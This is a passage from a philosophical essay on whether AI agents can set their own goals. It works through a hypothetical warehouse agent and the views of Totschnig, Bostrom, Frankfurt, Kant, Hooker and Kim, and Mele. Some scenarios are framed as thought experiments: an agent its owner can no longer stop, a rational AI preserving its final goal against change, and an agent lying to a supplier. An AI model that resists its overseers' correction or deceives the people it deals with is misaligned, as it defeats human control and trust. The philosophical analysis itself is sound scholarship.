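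An agent can meet the definition without changing its goal, because changing its domain of use is enough. Suppose the warehouse agent found that badly planned shifts were wasting tape, and began drawing up the packers' rotas without asking anyone. Its goal would be the same, but it would have moved beyond purchasing, so it could count as autonomous. The definition is also unclear about whether "goal" means only a final goal. If instrumental goals count, the agent would qualify by deciding to win a better freight contract. The word "intended" suggests that they don't count, since it refers to the goal that people meant the system to have.

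The stricter usage hasn't replaced the older one. bidt's *Autonomous systems*, an encyclopedia-style entry from a German research institute, also covers the EU's machinery rules. Under those rules, mobile machinery is autonomous if it has a mode that ensures its essential safety functions without an operator's permanent involvement, regardless of who chose its goal.

Researchers on software agents had connected autonomy with goals much earlier. In *A Formal Framework for Agency and Autonomy*, Luck and d'Inverno (1995) asked where an agent's goals come from. They use "agent" for any object that serves a goal, even someone else's, so a cup is an agent while it holds someone's coffee. Agents like this get their goals from other agents, which may have got them from others again. The chain has to start somewhere, and according to Luck and d'Inverno it starts with autonomous agents, which generate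 goals from motivations. A goal describes a state of affairs to bring about, whereas a motivation is a desire or preference that can give rise to goals. Greed, for example, is a motivation that might produce the goal of robbing a bank.

They wrote these definitions in Z, a specification language based on set theory. An agent is an object with at least one goal, and an autonomous agent is an agent that also has at least one motivation. For an ordinary agent, a function takes its goals, its perceptions and the state of its environment and returns its next actions:

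actions = f(goals, perceptions, environment)

An autonomous agent's motivations determine which action it chooses, given its goals and perceptions. Two agents with the same goals and perceptions can act differently because their motivations differ. Motivations can also produce new goals.

Luck and d'Inverno's main example is a robot that fits tyres to cars. Its motivations are achievement (defined in terms of fitting tyres), "hunger" for battery power, and self-preservation. Normally it gives itself the goal of fitting the next tyre. When its power runs low, it replaces that goal with recharging, and when it is about to overheat, it decides to pause. They call this robot autonomous because its goals respond to its surroundings and nobody imposes them.

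But somebody gave the robot its motivation to fit tyres. *Autonomy: Variable and Generative*, a later chapter co-written with Steve Munroe, accepts that motivations can be innate and that an agent may have a fixed range of them. The warehouse agent might then qualify as autonomous in the base case. If its maker built in a general preference for low costs, that preference could produce the goal of winning a better freight contract by June, much as greed produces the goal of robbing a bank. A defender of step 3 could accept this version of goal-setting while conceding little. Totschnig also requires that the agent be able to change its ultimate goals.

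### Why a rational agent might never change its goal

According to Totschnig, most writers on the long-term risks of AI think a rational machine would never change its final goal. He calls their reasoning the finality argument and attributes it to Nick Bostrom, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Stephen Omohundro, among others.

Suppose that in August the warehouse agent considers giving up its final goal, keeping the warehouse supplied at the lowest cost, to compile a complete record of the world's freight prices. It has to judge this option, like any other, by its current final goal. It predicts that an agent devoted to freight prices would spend the budget on data and let the tape run out. That is a terrible result by its current goal, so it rejects the change. The same would happen with almost any final goal and any replacement. Only a higher goal could justify replacing a final goal, and by definition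 no goal is higher.

The finality argument inspires both fear and hope. Bostrom imagines an AI whose final goal is to make paperclips. It improves itself until it far surpasses humans, but it keeps its goal and turns the whole universe into paperclips. The hope is that an AI with the goal of serving humanity would be just as persistent. If autonomy requires goal autonomy, the argument also implies that no fully rational agent with a final goal could be autonomous.

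Preserving one's present final goals is still discussed as an instrumental goal. *An Aristotelian ontology of instrumental goals* (2025) lists it as "goal content integrity" among the instrumental goals from the literature on advanced AI.

Totschnig begins with two objections to the finality argument that he considers inconclusive. One is that people sometimes change their ultimate goals, so a machine might too. A woman who has given years to a political cause, for example, may abandon it to devote herself to her family. Defenders of the argument answer that she never had a truly final goal. In their view, evolution and society gave her many instincts and influences, none of them supreme, and different ones prevailed at different times. They regard this as a flaw that a well-programmed machine needn't share. Totschnig thinks they are probably right about some people, but not about everyone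 who changes direction.

Totschnig's other inconclusive objection is that an intelligent being ought to be able to reconsider its goals. A person who wanted to turn everything into paperclips would seem mad. But Bostrom chose that goal partly because it looks absurd to humans, and he denies that an AI has to share human judgments of absurdity. Totschnig agrees that people shouldn't project human traits onto machines, but he accuses the other side of picturing a future general intelligence as if it were one of today's programs. Segerdahl (2022), commenting on the article for the Ethics Blog, suspected that the whole debate was about projecting the right human self-image onto AI, and asked whether that was a sensible aim.

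Southan, Ward and Semler later questioned whether rationality requires an agent to keep its goal in *A timing problem for instrumental convergence* (2025). They distinguish means-rationality, taking suitable means to one's ends, from ends-rationality, choosing ends for good reasons. An agent is irrational about means if it fails to take the means its goal requires. But once the warehouse agent has abandoned supply, it no longer has that goal, so neglecting the tape isn't irrational in this sense.

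This shows at most that an agent may drop its goal, not why it would. If supply is the only thing the warehouse agent ultimately cares about when it deliberates about the change, supply gives it no reason to switch. Gallow's *Instrumental Convergence?* also partly supports the finality argument. Using decision theory, he finds that instrumental rationality produces a bias towards preserving one's desires, even if those desires are picked at random. Such a bias makes a change of goal less likely, which is much weaker than the claim that a rational agent never changes its goal.

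### What counts as a paperclip

Totschnig mainly objects to the finality argument's assumption that an agent's final goal is entirely separate from its understanding of the world. He connects this assumption with Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, the claim that more or less any level of intelligence could go with more or less any final goal. He argues that an agent's understanding of the world affects both what its goal means and whether the agent considers the goal valid.

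He takes his example about meaning from the philosopher Steve Petersen. The paperclip AI has to decide what counts as a paperclip. Suppose it is about to turn the last paper, and the last people who could clip any, into bent pieces of wire. Would those pieces still be paperclips? If the AI concludes that a paperclip has to be usable, it will stop long before consuming the universe. The answer depends on what gives a word its meaning, which is a difficult question, and nobody can be sure how a superhuman intelligence would answer it.

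Petersen allowed for a possible exception. A programmer might specify objects of a certain alloy, shape and size, within set tolerances, and leave out their purpose. Totschnig thinks even this wouldn't fix the goal forever. The size might be in meters, and scientists define the meter by how far light travels in a vacuum in a fraction of a second. These terms all belong to physical theories that could turn out to be wrong. A chemist today would have a similar problem with an old order to collect phlogiston, the substance people once believed escaped from burning things. She could follow the order as its author understood it, which is impossible, or try to work out what the author would have wanted if he had known modern chemistry.

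de Blanc (2011), in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, describes the same difficulty. An agent may define its goal in terms of its model of the world, and then replace the model with a better one in which the goal is no longer well defined. It can't plan towards the goal until it has resolved this crisis. De Blanc wants designers to give agents a clear procedure for doing so. Totschnig draws a bolder conclusion, that an agent that learns about the world and reinterprets its goal is, "for all practical purposes", determining for itself what the goal will be. He counts this as full autonomy.

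Reinterpreting a given goal does not seem to amount to setting a new one. The warehouse agent might notice that cheap tape splits and that packers spend paid hours resealing boxes. It then starts to count those wages when it looks for the lowest cost, and buys better tape. The owner may be surprised, but she would probably say that the agent had understood her instruction better, and a good clerk would have done the same. An agent interpreting an instruction tries to work out what the owner meant, and can get it wrong. An agent that chose a new final goal could also be making a mistake, but not a mistake about what she meant.

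Totschnig also relies heavily on the fact that people couldn't predict how a superhuman AI would understand its goal. But that doesn't show the AI would govern itself, because next month's weather is also unpredictable and doesn't govern itself.

His case is better when the old description no longer settles what the goal is. Suppose the owner closes the building in June and has suppliers ship straight to her customers. "Keep the warehouse supplied" might then mean keeping the customers supplied, or it might mean nothing. The owner may never have thought about it, and if the agent can't ask her, it has to choose a reading that neither her words nor her intentions determine. That is partly a choice of goal, though only among goals close to the old one. A superhuman AI with a very strange picture of the world might face much larger gaps of this kind, and then reinterpreting a goal could come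 close to choosing one.

### Knowing that a goal is pointless

Totschnig thinks his argument about validity is stronger. A general intelligence would understand goals in general, so it would know that a goal gets its force from some value or principle it is supposed to serve, and is "irrelevant and moot" without one. He concludes that "we can be sure" it wouldn't pursue just any goal that people gave it. It would adopt a goal that seemed valid in light of values it recognized. Philosophers disagree about whether values come from the objective world, reason, evolution or each individual's will, but he argues that on any of these accounts we should expect a general AI to change its original goal.

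If this happened, it would be full goal autonomy. One reply is that an AI could understand all of this and not care. The warehouse agent might explain very well why cheap packing tape has no ultimate importance and still keep ordering it. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) states the orthogonality thesis in much this way. Being very good at means-ends reasoning doesn't guarantee that a system will have any particular final goal, such as human welfare or the objective moral good.

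*Architectural Wisdom* (2026) also defends the separation. It uses "intelligence" to mean optimizing within a given goal, and "wisdom" to mean questioning whether the goal is worth optimizing. A paperclip maker that never questioned its goal would lack wisdom but be no less intelligent.

Critics reply that this defines intelligence too narrowly. In *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality* (2021), Müller and Cannon argue that the orthogonality thesis is about instrumental intelligence, whereas the claim that AI will escape human control requires general intelligence. If so, the standard argument for existential risk from AI uses "intelligence" in two senses and is invalid. Olle Häggström defends the standard argument against them in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction* (2021). *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) calls paperclip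 scenarios "highly unrealistic" because they assume an absolute separation between intelligence and values.

*A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses* argues that people defend the orthogonality thesis as a bare theoretical possibility, then rely on a stronger claim when they estimate how likely hostile AI is. Even the bare possibility is a problem for Totschnig when he writes that "we can be sure". If a general intelligence could understand the nature of goals and still make paperclips forever, nobody can be sure. But elsewhere he claims only that a general AI "may very well" come to change its final goal. The orthogonality thesis doesn't contradict this, because it is about which goals an intelligent agent could have, not whether the agent would keep them. The finality argument is about whether an agent would keep its goals, but it applies only when the agent considers changing them as an option.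 If learning changes what an agent cares about, the agent may never have weighed the change against its old goal.

The computer scientist Louise Dennis, in *Computational Goals, Values and Decision-Making* (2020), accepts that AI systems may change their goals, partly because no agent has a perfect model of the world. Even an agent that always took the action it expected to serve its goal best might change that goal without foreseeing it. This defeats the claim that a rational agent's goal can never change, but it does little to show that such an agent is autonomous, because an agent that changes its goal by accident hasn't governed itself.

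Dennis also doubts that full autonomy requires a changeable final goal. She imagines an AI that permanently aims at the good of humanity. It makes paperclips while people need them, then turns to something else once there are enough. Many lay people would call this AI fully autonomous, and she doesn't find it obvious that they would be wrong. Its goal is so broad that it would leave the AI almost everything to decide. But a butler told to "keep the family happy" also has a great deal to decide, and the breadth of his instructions doesn't make them his own. Dennis's example seems to show that a broad goal can look like autonomy, which explains why lay people would use the word.

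### Whose goals they are

In *Human Goals are Constitutive of Agency in Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, Elena Popa grants that AI systems can be autonomous in the sense that they identify and pursue goals, but she thinks any goals they set are sub-goals that serve their designers' purposes. Her main example is software that monitors a user's mental health. When the evidence is unclear, the software may decide to overestimate the risk of self-harm. That decision makes sense only because the designers wanted people to seek help. In the same way, the warehouse agent's plan to win a better freight contract makes sense only because the owner wants cheap supplies.

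Popa contrasts AI systems with animals, whose goals of survival and reproduction don't come from a designer. She argues that the contrast would remain even if engineers built artificial life forms that reproduced, because these life forms would reproduce for the sake of the research project. For example, scientists might have designed them to reproduce so that nobody had to build every generation from scratch.

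Popa's account fits the base case well, but variant (c) is harder because neither the owner nor the designer wanted a complete record of freight prices. She would probably call this a design failure. She discusses a robot toy that learns to run around the apartment and injures a child, and concludes that its designers should have allowed for safety as well as entertainment. That may be the right lesson for designers, but it leaves open whose goal the freight record is. If the agent really pursues the record for its own sake, the agent is the only candidate left.

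A goal can come from one person and later belong to another. A daughter may want to run the family farm because her parents raised her to want it, but after thirty years it would be odd to say the goal is still theirs. Popa could answer that the daughter, unlike the warehouse agent, can decide against farming. But that answer relies on her ability to revise the goal, not on the goal's origin.

### Choosing a first goal

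A stricter version of the view would require an agent to have chosen all its goals, including the first. It is hard to see how any agent could do that. If it chooses its first goal by some standard, it already cares about meeting that standard, and it didn't choose to care. If it has no standard, it can only pick at random, like the agent that Sanchis built, and a random goal is no more its own than one its owner supplied. Luck and d'Inverno avoid this problem by starting the agent with motivations, and Totschnig by starting it with values.

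Humans would fail this stricter test. A baby wants milk and warmth before it can choose anything. The clerk chose his evening classes, but partly because of interests and ambitions he had not chosen. A requirement that no human can meet is useless for deciding whether a machine is as autonomous as a human. The view is more plausible if it requires only that an agent be able to revise the goals it starts with.

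Humans seem able to set their own goals, and *The Computational Boundary of a “Self”* suggests one reason they need to. A fish can succeed at surviving because it looks only a short time ahead. People know they will eventually die, and they can care about what happens after their deaths, so they have reason to put other goals before survival.

The regress can start again here, though. The woman who left politics for her family presumably had a reason. If she wanted only one thing all along, such as to be loved, then politics and family were both means to it, and her final goal never changed. The finality argument would then apply to her as it does to the paperclip AI.

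Humans may be able to change their goals because of a trait that defenders of that argument call a flaw. If the woman cares about several things for their own sake, and none of them is supreme, she can judge any one of them by the others. She may decide, out of love for her children, that the political cause isn't worth the sacrifice, and years later return to it out of a sense of justice. Over a lifetime she could revise many of her goals without needing a standard outside everything she cares about. Totschnig thinks people sometimes change direction because they arrive at a new outlook on where value comes from, and not only because their minds are disorganized. His explanation is compatible with the one based on having several goals, because a new outlook could hardly move someone who cared only about the old goal.

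An AGI with only one final goal probably couldn't deliberately replace it, whereas one with several might be able to replace one of them. Having several isn't enough, though. The tyre-fitting robot has three motivations that can interrupt each other, but its need for electrical power never leads it to question whether tyres are worth fitting.

### The warehouse agent in August

If autonomy requires goal autonomy, the differences between the base case and variants (a) and (b) don't affect how autonomous the agent is. The owner's approval of each order in variant (a) doesn't make the agent less autonomous, because choosing suppliers isn't choosing a goal. The agent in variant (b) is no more autonomous than before, even though the owner can no longer stop it, because its goal is still assigned.

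The base case is less clear than it looks, because goal autonomy is a capacity and the description gives the agent's final goal without saying whether the agent could give it up. One agent might be unable to question the goal of supply, while another might reconsider it in April and decide to keep it. Both could place the same orders all year, just as a clerk who considers resigning but stays does the same work as one who never considers it.

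In variant (c), the goal does change, and the verdict depends on how. The table compares four possible explanations.

| Why the agent now pursues freight prices | ISO/IEC 22989 | Luck and d'Inverno | Totschnig |
|---|---|---|---|
| A rival tampered with it | Not autonomous | Not on this evidence | Not on this evidence |
| A memory fault replaced the goal | Autonomous, if a fault counts as a capability | Not on this evidence | Not on this evidence |
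| A built-in curiosity produced the new goal | Autonomous | Autonomous | Unclear |
| It decided that supply wasn't worth pursuing | Autonomous | Autonomous, if a motivation lay behind the decision | Autonomous |

It is unclear how Totschnig would judge built-in curiosity, because he wants the new goal to come from the agent's own understanding of the world. He would see a curiosity that the agent couldn't question as another fixed goal. The memory fault shows a weakness in the ISO/IEC wording, which mentions outside interference but doesn't address whether the system had any reason for the change.

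The last explanation fits the view best, but it conflicts with the example's premise that supply was the agent's only final goal. An agent that cared about nothing else would have had no reason to decide against supply. If the agent did decide that supply wasn't worth pursuing, it must already have cared about something else in July, perhaps keeping accurate records, even though it had ordered only tape and boxes until then.

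## The case that autonomy requires reflection, reasons and the right history

If the warehouse agent decides in August that supply isn't worth pursuing, it has changed its final goal. Many philosophers would want to know more before calling this self-government, because people also drop goals under the influence of a craving, a slogan or a hypnotist. Some would ask whether the agent examined its motives and approved of the one it acted on. Followers of Kant would ask whether it acted on reasons that hold for anyone. Others would ask where it got the values it judged by. An agent could meet one of these conditions without meeting the others.

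### Wanting to want something

Harry Frankfurt's 1971 article "Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person" gives the best-known account of reflection. Course notes from Pomona College collect its definitions. A first-order desire is a desire to do something, such as smoke a cigarette. A person's will is the first-order desire that actually moves her to act. A second-order desire is a desire to have a certain first-order desire, and a second-order volition is a desire for a certain first-order desire to be one's will. A doctor who treats addicts might want to feel their craving for a drug in order to understand it, but not want the craving to move him to take the drug. He would have a second-order desire but no second-order volition.

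Frankfurt calls a creature with first-order desires but no second-order volitions a wanton. He counts all non-human animals and young children as wantons, along with some adults. An unwilling addict wants the drug but also wants that desire not to move him to act. If he takes the drug anyway, he can say that a force other than his own moved him. A wanton addict may also have conflicting desires, but he doesn't care which one he acts on. Frankfurt denies that wantons are persons. Lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare describe this as a bit stipulative, since most people would still call a wanton adult a person.

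Formosa (2021), in *Robot Autonomy vs. Human Autonomy*, treats Frankfurt's account of persons and free will as a theory of autonomy, on which people act autonomously if they act on desires that they desire to have. Gerald Dworkin (1981), in *The Concept of Autonomy*, likewise held that people are autonomous only when they identify with the influences that motivate them, and added that this identification must meet certain procedural constraints. Hakli and Mäkelä, in *Robots, Autonomy, and Responsibility*, quote Dworkin's later definition of autonomy as a "second-order capacity to reflect critically upon one's first-order preferences and desires", which includes the ability to change those desires in light of higher-order values.

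A wanton can reason carefully about how to get what it wants, but it never considers whether to want it. The warehouse agent in the base case fits this description fairly closely, because it never examines its goal.

The finality argument complicates that verdict because it implies that the agent wants to go on wanting supply. That is a desire about which desire should move it, so by Frankfurt's definition the agent has a second-order volition and isn't a wanton. But the agent's only standard for approving of the goal is the goal itself.

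Frankfurt describes a similar human case, a willing addict who is delighted with his addiction. In Frankfurt's view, the addict takes the drug of his own free will, but his will isn't free, because he would crave the drug whatever he thought about craving it. Scanlon says it is only a coincidence that the addict acts on a desire he wants to act on. In the warehouse agent, the desire produces its own approval, so the match isn't even a coincidence. Dworkin's definition handles this case better than Frankfurt's, because it requires an ability to change one's desires in light of higher-order values, and an agent that cares only about supply has no such values.

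### The regress objection

Gary Watson asked in 1975 why second-order volitions should represent a person any more than her other desires do. She could be a wanton about these volitions, having them without caring whether she does. If she has to endorse a second-order desire through a third-order one, then she has to endorse the third through a fourth, and so on without end. Frankfurt had said that a person can stop the series by committing herself decisively to one of her desires. Peeters, in *Frankfurt on Identification and Satisfaction*, quotes Watson's reply that this is "arbitrary", because it forbids any further question.

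Frankfurt later admitted that his idea of decisive commitment had been "terribly obscure". He compared it to checking a sum, where someone who has checked twice can stop without being arbitrary because she is confident that further checks would give the same answer. Later still, he appealed to satisfaction, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Personal Autonomy* explains as an absence of "restlessness or resistance" towards one's motives. Peeters thinks these answers end the regress but don't give sufficient grounds for calling someone a person.

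A machine can also achieve satisfaction too easily. A woman's lack of resistance to her ambition is significant because her other desires could have resisted it, but an agent with a single final goal has nothing that could resist that goal.

*Disputing Autonomy* (2008) distinguishes two ways of answering the regress. Frankfurt appeals to the structure of a person's desires, and Dworkin to the procedure by which she came to endorse them. Watson preferred to identify a person's point of view with her judgments about what is worth doing. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Personal Autonomy* (2002) describes a woman who judges that she has overriding reason to give up her child for adoption, yet can't recognize herself in that action. According to the same entry, the desire to govern oneself may be the only desire from which nobody could be alienated. If that desire lies behind everything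 an agent does, we can't use it to distinguish the actions she governs from those she doesn't.

The regress therefore remains a problem for theories of reflection. But it applies to humans as much as to machines, so it gives no reason to consider the warehouse agent less autonomous than its owner.

### A model that criticizes its own plans

*Artificial Persons* (Howells-Whitaker and Lazar, 2026) describes current AI agents as able to choose among actions and adjust their plans in response to feedback. An agent can do this, and so appear to reflect, without questioning its goals. Suppose the warehouse agent drafts an order to the cheaper supplier, notes that this supplier delivered late twice in March, and rewrites the order. It has criticized a means to its goal, which a rational wanton can also do. It would begin to reflect in Dworkin's sense if it asked whether low costs should matter so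 much, and could act on the answer.

*What Do LLM Agents Do When Left Alone?* (2025) reports on AI agents that were given no task. Agents running on OpenAI's GPT-5 and o3 set themselves projects in all six runs. Those running on Anthropic's Opus turned to philosophical inquiry in all three of theirs, building elaborate conceptual frameworks before reaching the limits of what they could know. The researchers suggest that such patterns come from training. An agent can analyze itself at length without evaluating its motives, and the uniform results look more like a disposition of each model than conclusions the agents reached separately. But this uniformity doesn't show that the agents can't reflect, since people who reflect also have stable intellectual habits.

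Howells-Whitaker and Lazar argue that an AI would also need the capacity to form, revise and rationally pursue a conception of its own good. They take this idea from John Rawls, who connects the capacity with rational autonomy. In their view, an AI could have it without feelings, but would have to be able to write and amend a stable account of what it values, and that account would have to guide its behavior reliably. They don't think current agents have this capacity, and they expect that developers would have to build it in deliberately.

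Van Lier and Muñoz-Gil (2024), in *Artificial Agency and Large Language Models*, hold that governing one's behavior by self-made rules requires some form of consciousness. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar, by contrast, argue that something with no feelings can value things. They give the example of an artist who is devoted to her work and indifferent to her own happiness. This shows that a person can value things other than feelings, but not that something without feelings can value anything. For that, they rely on the claim that a reliable disposition to weigh something in deliberation plays the same role as caring about it. The claim is plausible for explaining behavior but much more contentious as an account of what caring is.

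Imagine that the warehouse agent keeps a file on what is worth doing, and in April adds that it shouldn't save money by exhausting the packers. If this changes what the agent orders, the file functions as the higher-order values in Dworkin's definition, and supply at lowest cost is no longer the agent's only goal. Otherwise, the file has no effect on its decisions. Wakeman, in *Autonomy, second-order states, and critical reflection*, points out that this is hard to check in people, because the same behavior fits competing descriptions and people can't observe their own mental processes. The agent might be easier to check, because its owner could edit the file and see what it orders.

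The base-case agent has no such file. As described, it criticizes its orders but not its goal, so it fails Dworkin's version of the reflection condition. The owner's clicks in variant (a) and her loss of control in variant (b) don't change that.

### Giving oneself a law

Frankfurt's theory places no limit on what an agent may endorse, so a person could reflect for years and wholeheartedly approve of her own cruelty. Kant also thought of autonomy as a kind of self-government, but his theory does limit what an agent may endorse. According to Formosa, the ancient Greeks mainly used the word for cities that governed themselves. Kant connected it with reason, which lets people govern themselves without obeying others. Later writers loosened his idea to cover anyone who acts on desires that are authentically her own.

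For Kant, an autonomous being gives itself a law, and a law applies to everyone in the same position. His test is to act only on a maxim that one could also will as a universal law. A maxim is the principle behind an action, such as "I will lie when it gets me a discount." *Formalizing Kantian Ethics* (2026) turns this test into a logical axiom from which an AI agent could derive particular duties.

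Picking whatever goal one likes is therefore not autonomy in Kant's sense. If the warehouse agent switched from supply to freight prices on a whim, it would not be acting on a principle that could bind anyone, and Kant would regard it as no more autonomous than if its owner had made the switch. The law is still the agent's own because the agent arrives at it by reasoning, much as a student who works out a sum accepts the answer on her own judgment, although she can't change it.

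### Hooker and Kim's argument

Hooker and Kim (2019), in *Truly Autonomous Machines Are Ethical*, apply this tradition to machines. They complain that the usual AI definitions, including those of Franklin and Graesser and of Luck and d'Inverno, describe only independence. A merely independent care robot might put its owner's cat in the microwave to make dinner. A truly autonomous machine, they argue, couldn't be unethical:

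1. An action is autonomous only if the agent's reasons for it can explain it.
2. An agent's reasons can explain an action only if they are coherent.
3. Ethical principles are necessary conditions for the coherence of an agent's reasons.
4. So no autonomous action is unethical.

Their own summary has "if" in step 1, but the conclusion needs "only if", and the rest of their article supports that reading.

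Step 1 depends on a distinction between action and mere behavior. Biology and chemistry fully explain why a mosquito bites. They also explain why a man with hiccups holds his breath, but his behavior has a second explanation, that he has heard this helps and wants the hiccups to stop. Hooker and Kim call behavior an action if it has both kinds of explanation. An action can therefore have physical causes, and Hooker and Kim leave the wider problem of determinism open.

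Step 3 relies on the idea that if a reason justifies an action for one agent, it justifies that action for any agent in the same position. From this the paper derives a generalization principle, which states that an agent must be able to rationally believe that its reasons are consistent with everyone who has the same reasons acting the same way.

Suppose the warehouse agent falsely tells the tape supplier that a competitor has offered a lower price, expecting the supplier to believe it and give a discount. If every buyer with that reason invented an offer, suppliers would stop believing such claims, and the lie would no longer work. On Hooker and Kim's view, the agent both adopts a policy of lying and, because the policy would defeat its purpose, doesn't adopt it. Its reasons are incoherent and so can't explain what it did, which makes the lie mere behavior, like a hiccup.

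The principle doesn't forbid every lie. Office workers in Amsterdam told the Nazi police that they didn't know where Anne Frank's family was hiding. They lied to avoid tipping off the police, and they would have succeeded even if everyone with the same reason had lied and the police had believed none of them.

But the warehouse agent's lie seems easy to explain. If the owner asks why it invented an offer, "to get a discount" is a complete answer. It may be a bad justification, but Hooker and Kim say that an agent's reasons needn't be good or convincing to explain its action. Their argument requires an explanation to meet a standard that seems to apply only to justifications. A Kantian could reply that acting for a reason always involves seeing the action as justified. That may be true of many human actions, but people also do things they know they can't justify.

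The principle can also rule out harmless behavior. Suppose the agent books its deliveries for Tuesdays because carriers are quiet then. If every buyer with that reason chose Tuesdays, carriers would be busy and the reason would no longer hold, so the principle rules out the booking. Yet nobody would call the booking unethical or incoherent. Hooker and Kim could answer that the agent's real plan is to book whichever day is quiet, and that buyers who all followed this plan would spread their deliveries over the week.

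Hooker and Kim give the example of a driverless ambulance whose designer lets it use the siren on non-emergency trips, with a separate rule for each route and hour. Each rule is so narrow that drivers would hardly notice if everyone followed it. Hooker and Kim therefore test the general plan behind the rules, which is to use the siren to save time. That plan fails because drivers would learn to ignore ambulances. The result of the test depends on finding the reason the machine acts on, which is harder when the machine runs on a neural network. Hooker and Kim say that such a network's output is only a cause of a robot's behavior, and that an autonomous robot must also generate reasons. If an agent lied to a supplier and then wrote out a respectable reason, it would pass the test only if nobody checked whether it had acted on that reason.

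The conclusion that no autonomous action is unethical also implies that no one has ever autonomously done wrong. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses Othello, who murders Desdemona on a false belief and for terrible reasons, but still seems to be the author of what he does. Hooker and Kim could reply that Othello is an autonomous being who failed to act autonomously, since they describe ethics as a call to exercise one's capacity for autonomous action. This sounds right, but it undermines their assurance that truly autonomous machines would be safe, because a machine could also have the capacity and fail to use it. *AI Rights with an Off-Switch* (2026) makes the more modest claim that systems without moral autonomy are a greater risk because they are less likely to arrive at moral behavior on their own.

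The reasons-responsive view sets a weaker condition that avoids most of these problems. It holds that an agent governs itself only if it can recognize and act on a sufficiently wide range of reasons for and against what it does. *Autonomy and Orthonomy* defends a related position, that self-government always depends on the capacity to govern oneself well, though an agent with that capacity can still do wrong. Reath (1998), in *Autonomy, ethical*, describes the opposing view, that an agent can be autonomous with any values it adopts for itself.

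Suppose a packer tells the warehouse agent that a heavy shelf above her bench is coming loose. The agent compares what a collapse would do to deliveries with what a repair would cost. It may understand that she could be hurt, but it counts this only as a cost or a delay. Because it responds to such a narrow range of reasons, it isn't autonomous on a reasons-responsive view. On Hooker and Kim's view, autonomy varies from one action to the next. Buying tape because stock is low could be autonomous, even though the owner chose the goal, but lying to the supplier couldn't be.

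### Ann and Beth

An agent might reflect on its values and respond to a wide range of reasons only because someone tampered with it. Hakli and Mäkelä quote in full an example from Alfred Mele's 1995 book *Autonomous Agents*. Ann is a philosopher who works twelve hours a day, seven days a week, and loves it. Beth is just as talented but values many things above philosophy, for reasons she has refined over years of careful thought. Their dean wants Beth to be like Ann. When persuasion fails, he secretly hires psychologists to work out Ann's values, and brainwashers to give Beth the same values and remove any competing ones.

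Beth now works as hard as Ann and enjoys it as much. Like Ann, she endorses her values if she reflects on them. Mele concludes that Ann is autonomous and Beth isn't. Since the two are psychologically alike in every relevant respect, only their histories can explain the difference. Dworkin's procedural constraints might distinguish them, but Frankfurt's theory doesn't, because Beth acts on desires she wants to have.

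Mele explains the difference by a kind of compulsion. A value is practically unsheddable for someone if her psychology prevents her from voluntarily creating conditions in which she could get rid of it or greatly weaken it. If she didn't arrange this herself, the value is compelled, and she doesn't hold it authentically. Compulsion doesn't require overwriting earlier values. Mele imagines a devil who creates an agent with unsheddable values, and counts those values as compelled too.

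Hakli and Mäkelä think robots are in the same position as the devil's creature. Other critics typically name a capacity that robots lack, such as emotion, and engineers reply that they will build it into the next generation. Hakli and Mäkelä therefore assume a robot has every such capacity, including consciousness, emotions and the ability to reflect on its values and adopt the best-supported ones. They argue that it still might not be autonomous, because engineering these capacities is closer to what the dean did to Beth than to how Ann acquired her values.

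Learning doesn't solve the problem, in their view. A robot needs some objective before it will do anything, even learn. In reinforcement learning, this objective is a reward function, which scores the robot's behavior. Its designers choose the function, it guides everything the robot learns, and the robot apparently can't shed it. They contrast the robot with a soldier's son who adopts his tyrannical father's values and becomes a mercenary, then suffers a crisis, gives up nearly all of those values and becomes a peace activist.

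On this view, the warehouse agent isn't autonomous in any variant. In the previous section's example, a rival's tampering in August meant that the change of goal wasn't evidence of autonomy. But if engineers had installed the original goal and the agent couldn't give it up, that goal was no more authentic than the new one. Even an agent that decided against supply after long reflection would have judged it by other values that its engineers had given it.

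### Training and upbringing

Hakli and Mäkelä anticipate the objection that humans don't choose their genes or their upbringing either. They claim only that some kinds of outside cause undermine autonomy, and that robots, by practical necessity, get their character from one of those kinds.

Their own account of compulsion makes this hard to defend. They accept that compulsion needn't come from an agent. Evolution gave babies a desire for warmth and an aversion to pain before they could control anything in their minds, and most adults can't shed either. By Mele's definition, these attitudes seem to be compelled. Either humans aren't autonomous, or a person can live authentically even though some of their basic attitudes were compelled. If a person can, Hakli and Mäkelä need a further reason why a robot can't. The soldier's son shows that people can shed many attitudes they didn't choose, but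 presumably he could do so only because he kept others, such as a horror of bloodshed.

The reward function is also a weaker example than it appears, because developers may use it only during training. In that case it shapes the agent's values, much as praise shapes a child's, but it isn't necessarily one of those values. Whether the trained agent can give up its values is a separate question.

Beth's treatment does differ from a good education, but according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, it is very hard to say how without presupposing the idea of autonomy one is trying to explain. One suggestion is that the dean acted deliberately, but so do teachers and parents. Bales (2024), in *Against Willing Servitude*, also doubts that deliberate design is enough to impair autonomy, since he doesn't think his own would be impaired if a god had designed him.

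The problem could instead be that the brainwashers destroyed values Beth already had. A new system has no values to destroy, so on this account its initial training would not threaten its autonomy, though later training might. Bales notes that AIs could undergo something like brainwashing if machine learning changed their desires along the way, although he sets such cases aside.

In his own proposal, a being's autonomy depends partly on why it was designed to have its goals. He considers future AIs that matter morally, are about as sophisticated as humans, and come into existence wanting only to serve. Although they are happy and free to leave, he argues that their autonomy is still impaired, because they were given their desires to serve their creators' interests. A creator who chose a being's goals with its flourishing in mind, and left it substantial freedom in pursuing them, might preserve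 its autonomy.

The warehouse agent has the kind of desires Bales objects to, whether or not the agent matters morally. But his proposal makes autonomy depend partly on a creator's intentions. Some parents have children because they need help on the farm, and others have them out of love. If both raise their daughters the same way, with the same schooling and the same freedom to leave, it is hard to believe that only one daughter grows up autonomous. The parents who wanted labor may have done something wrong without making their daughter less autonomous.

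A better test is whether the process leaves people able to question the attitudes it gave them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a form of indoctrination that removes this ability, so that people are governed by their "programmers". Education, at its best, gives students reasons they can weigh and later reject. Training by reward adjusts a system until its behavior changes, without offering it reasons. However, much of a toddler's education works like this too, and some AI training involves more than reward. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar mention the constitution Anthropic wrote for its Claude models, which is meant to give them a general sense of who they are and what they ought to value.

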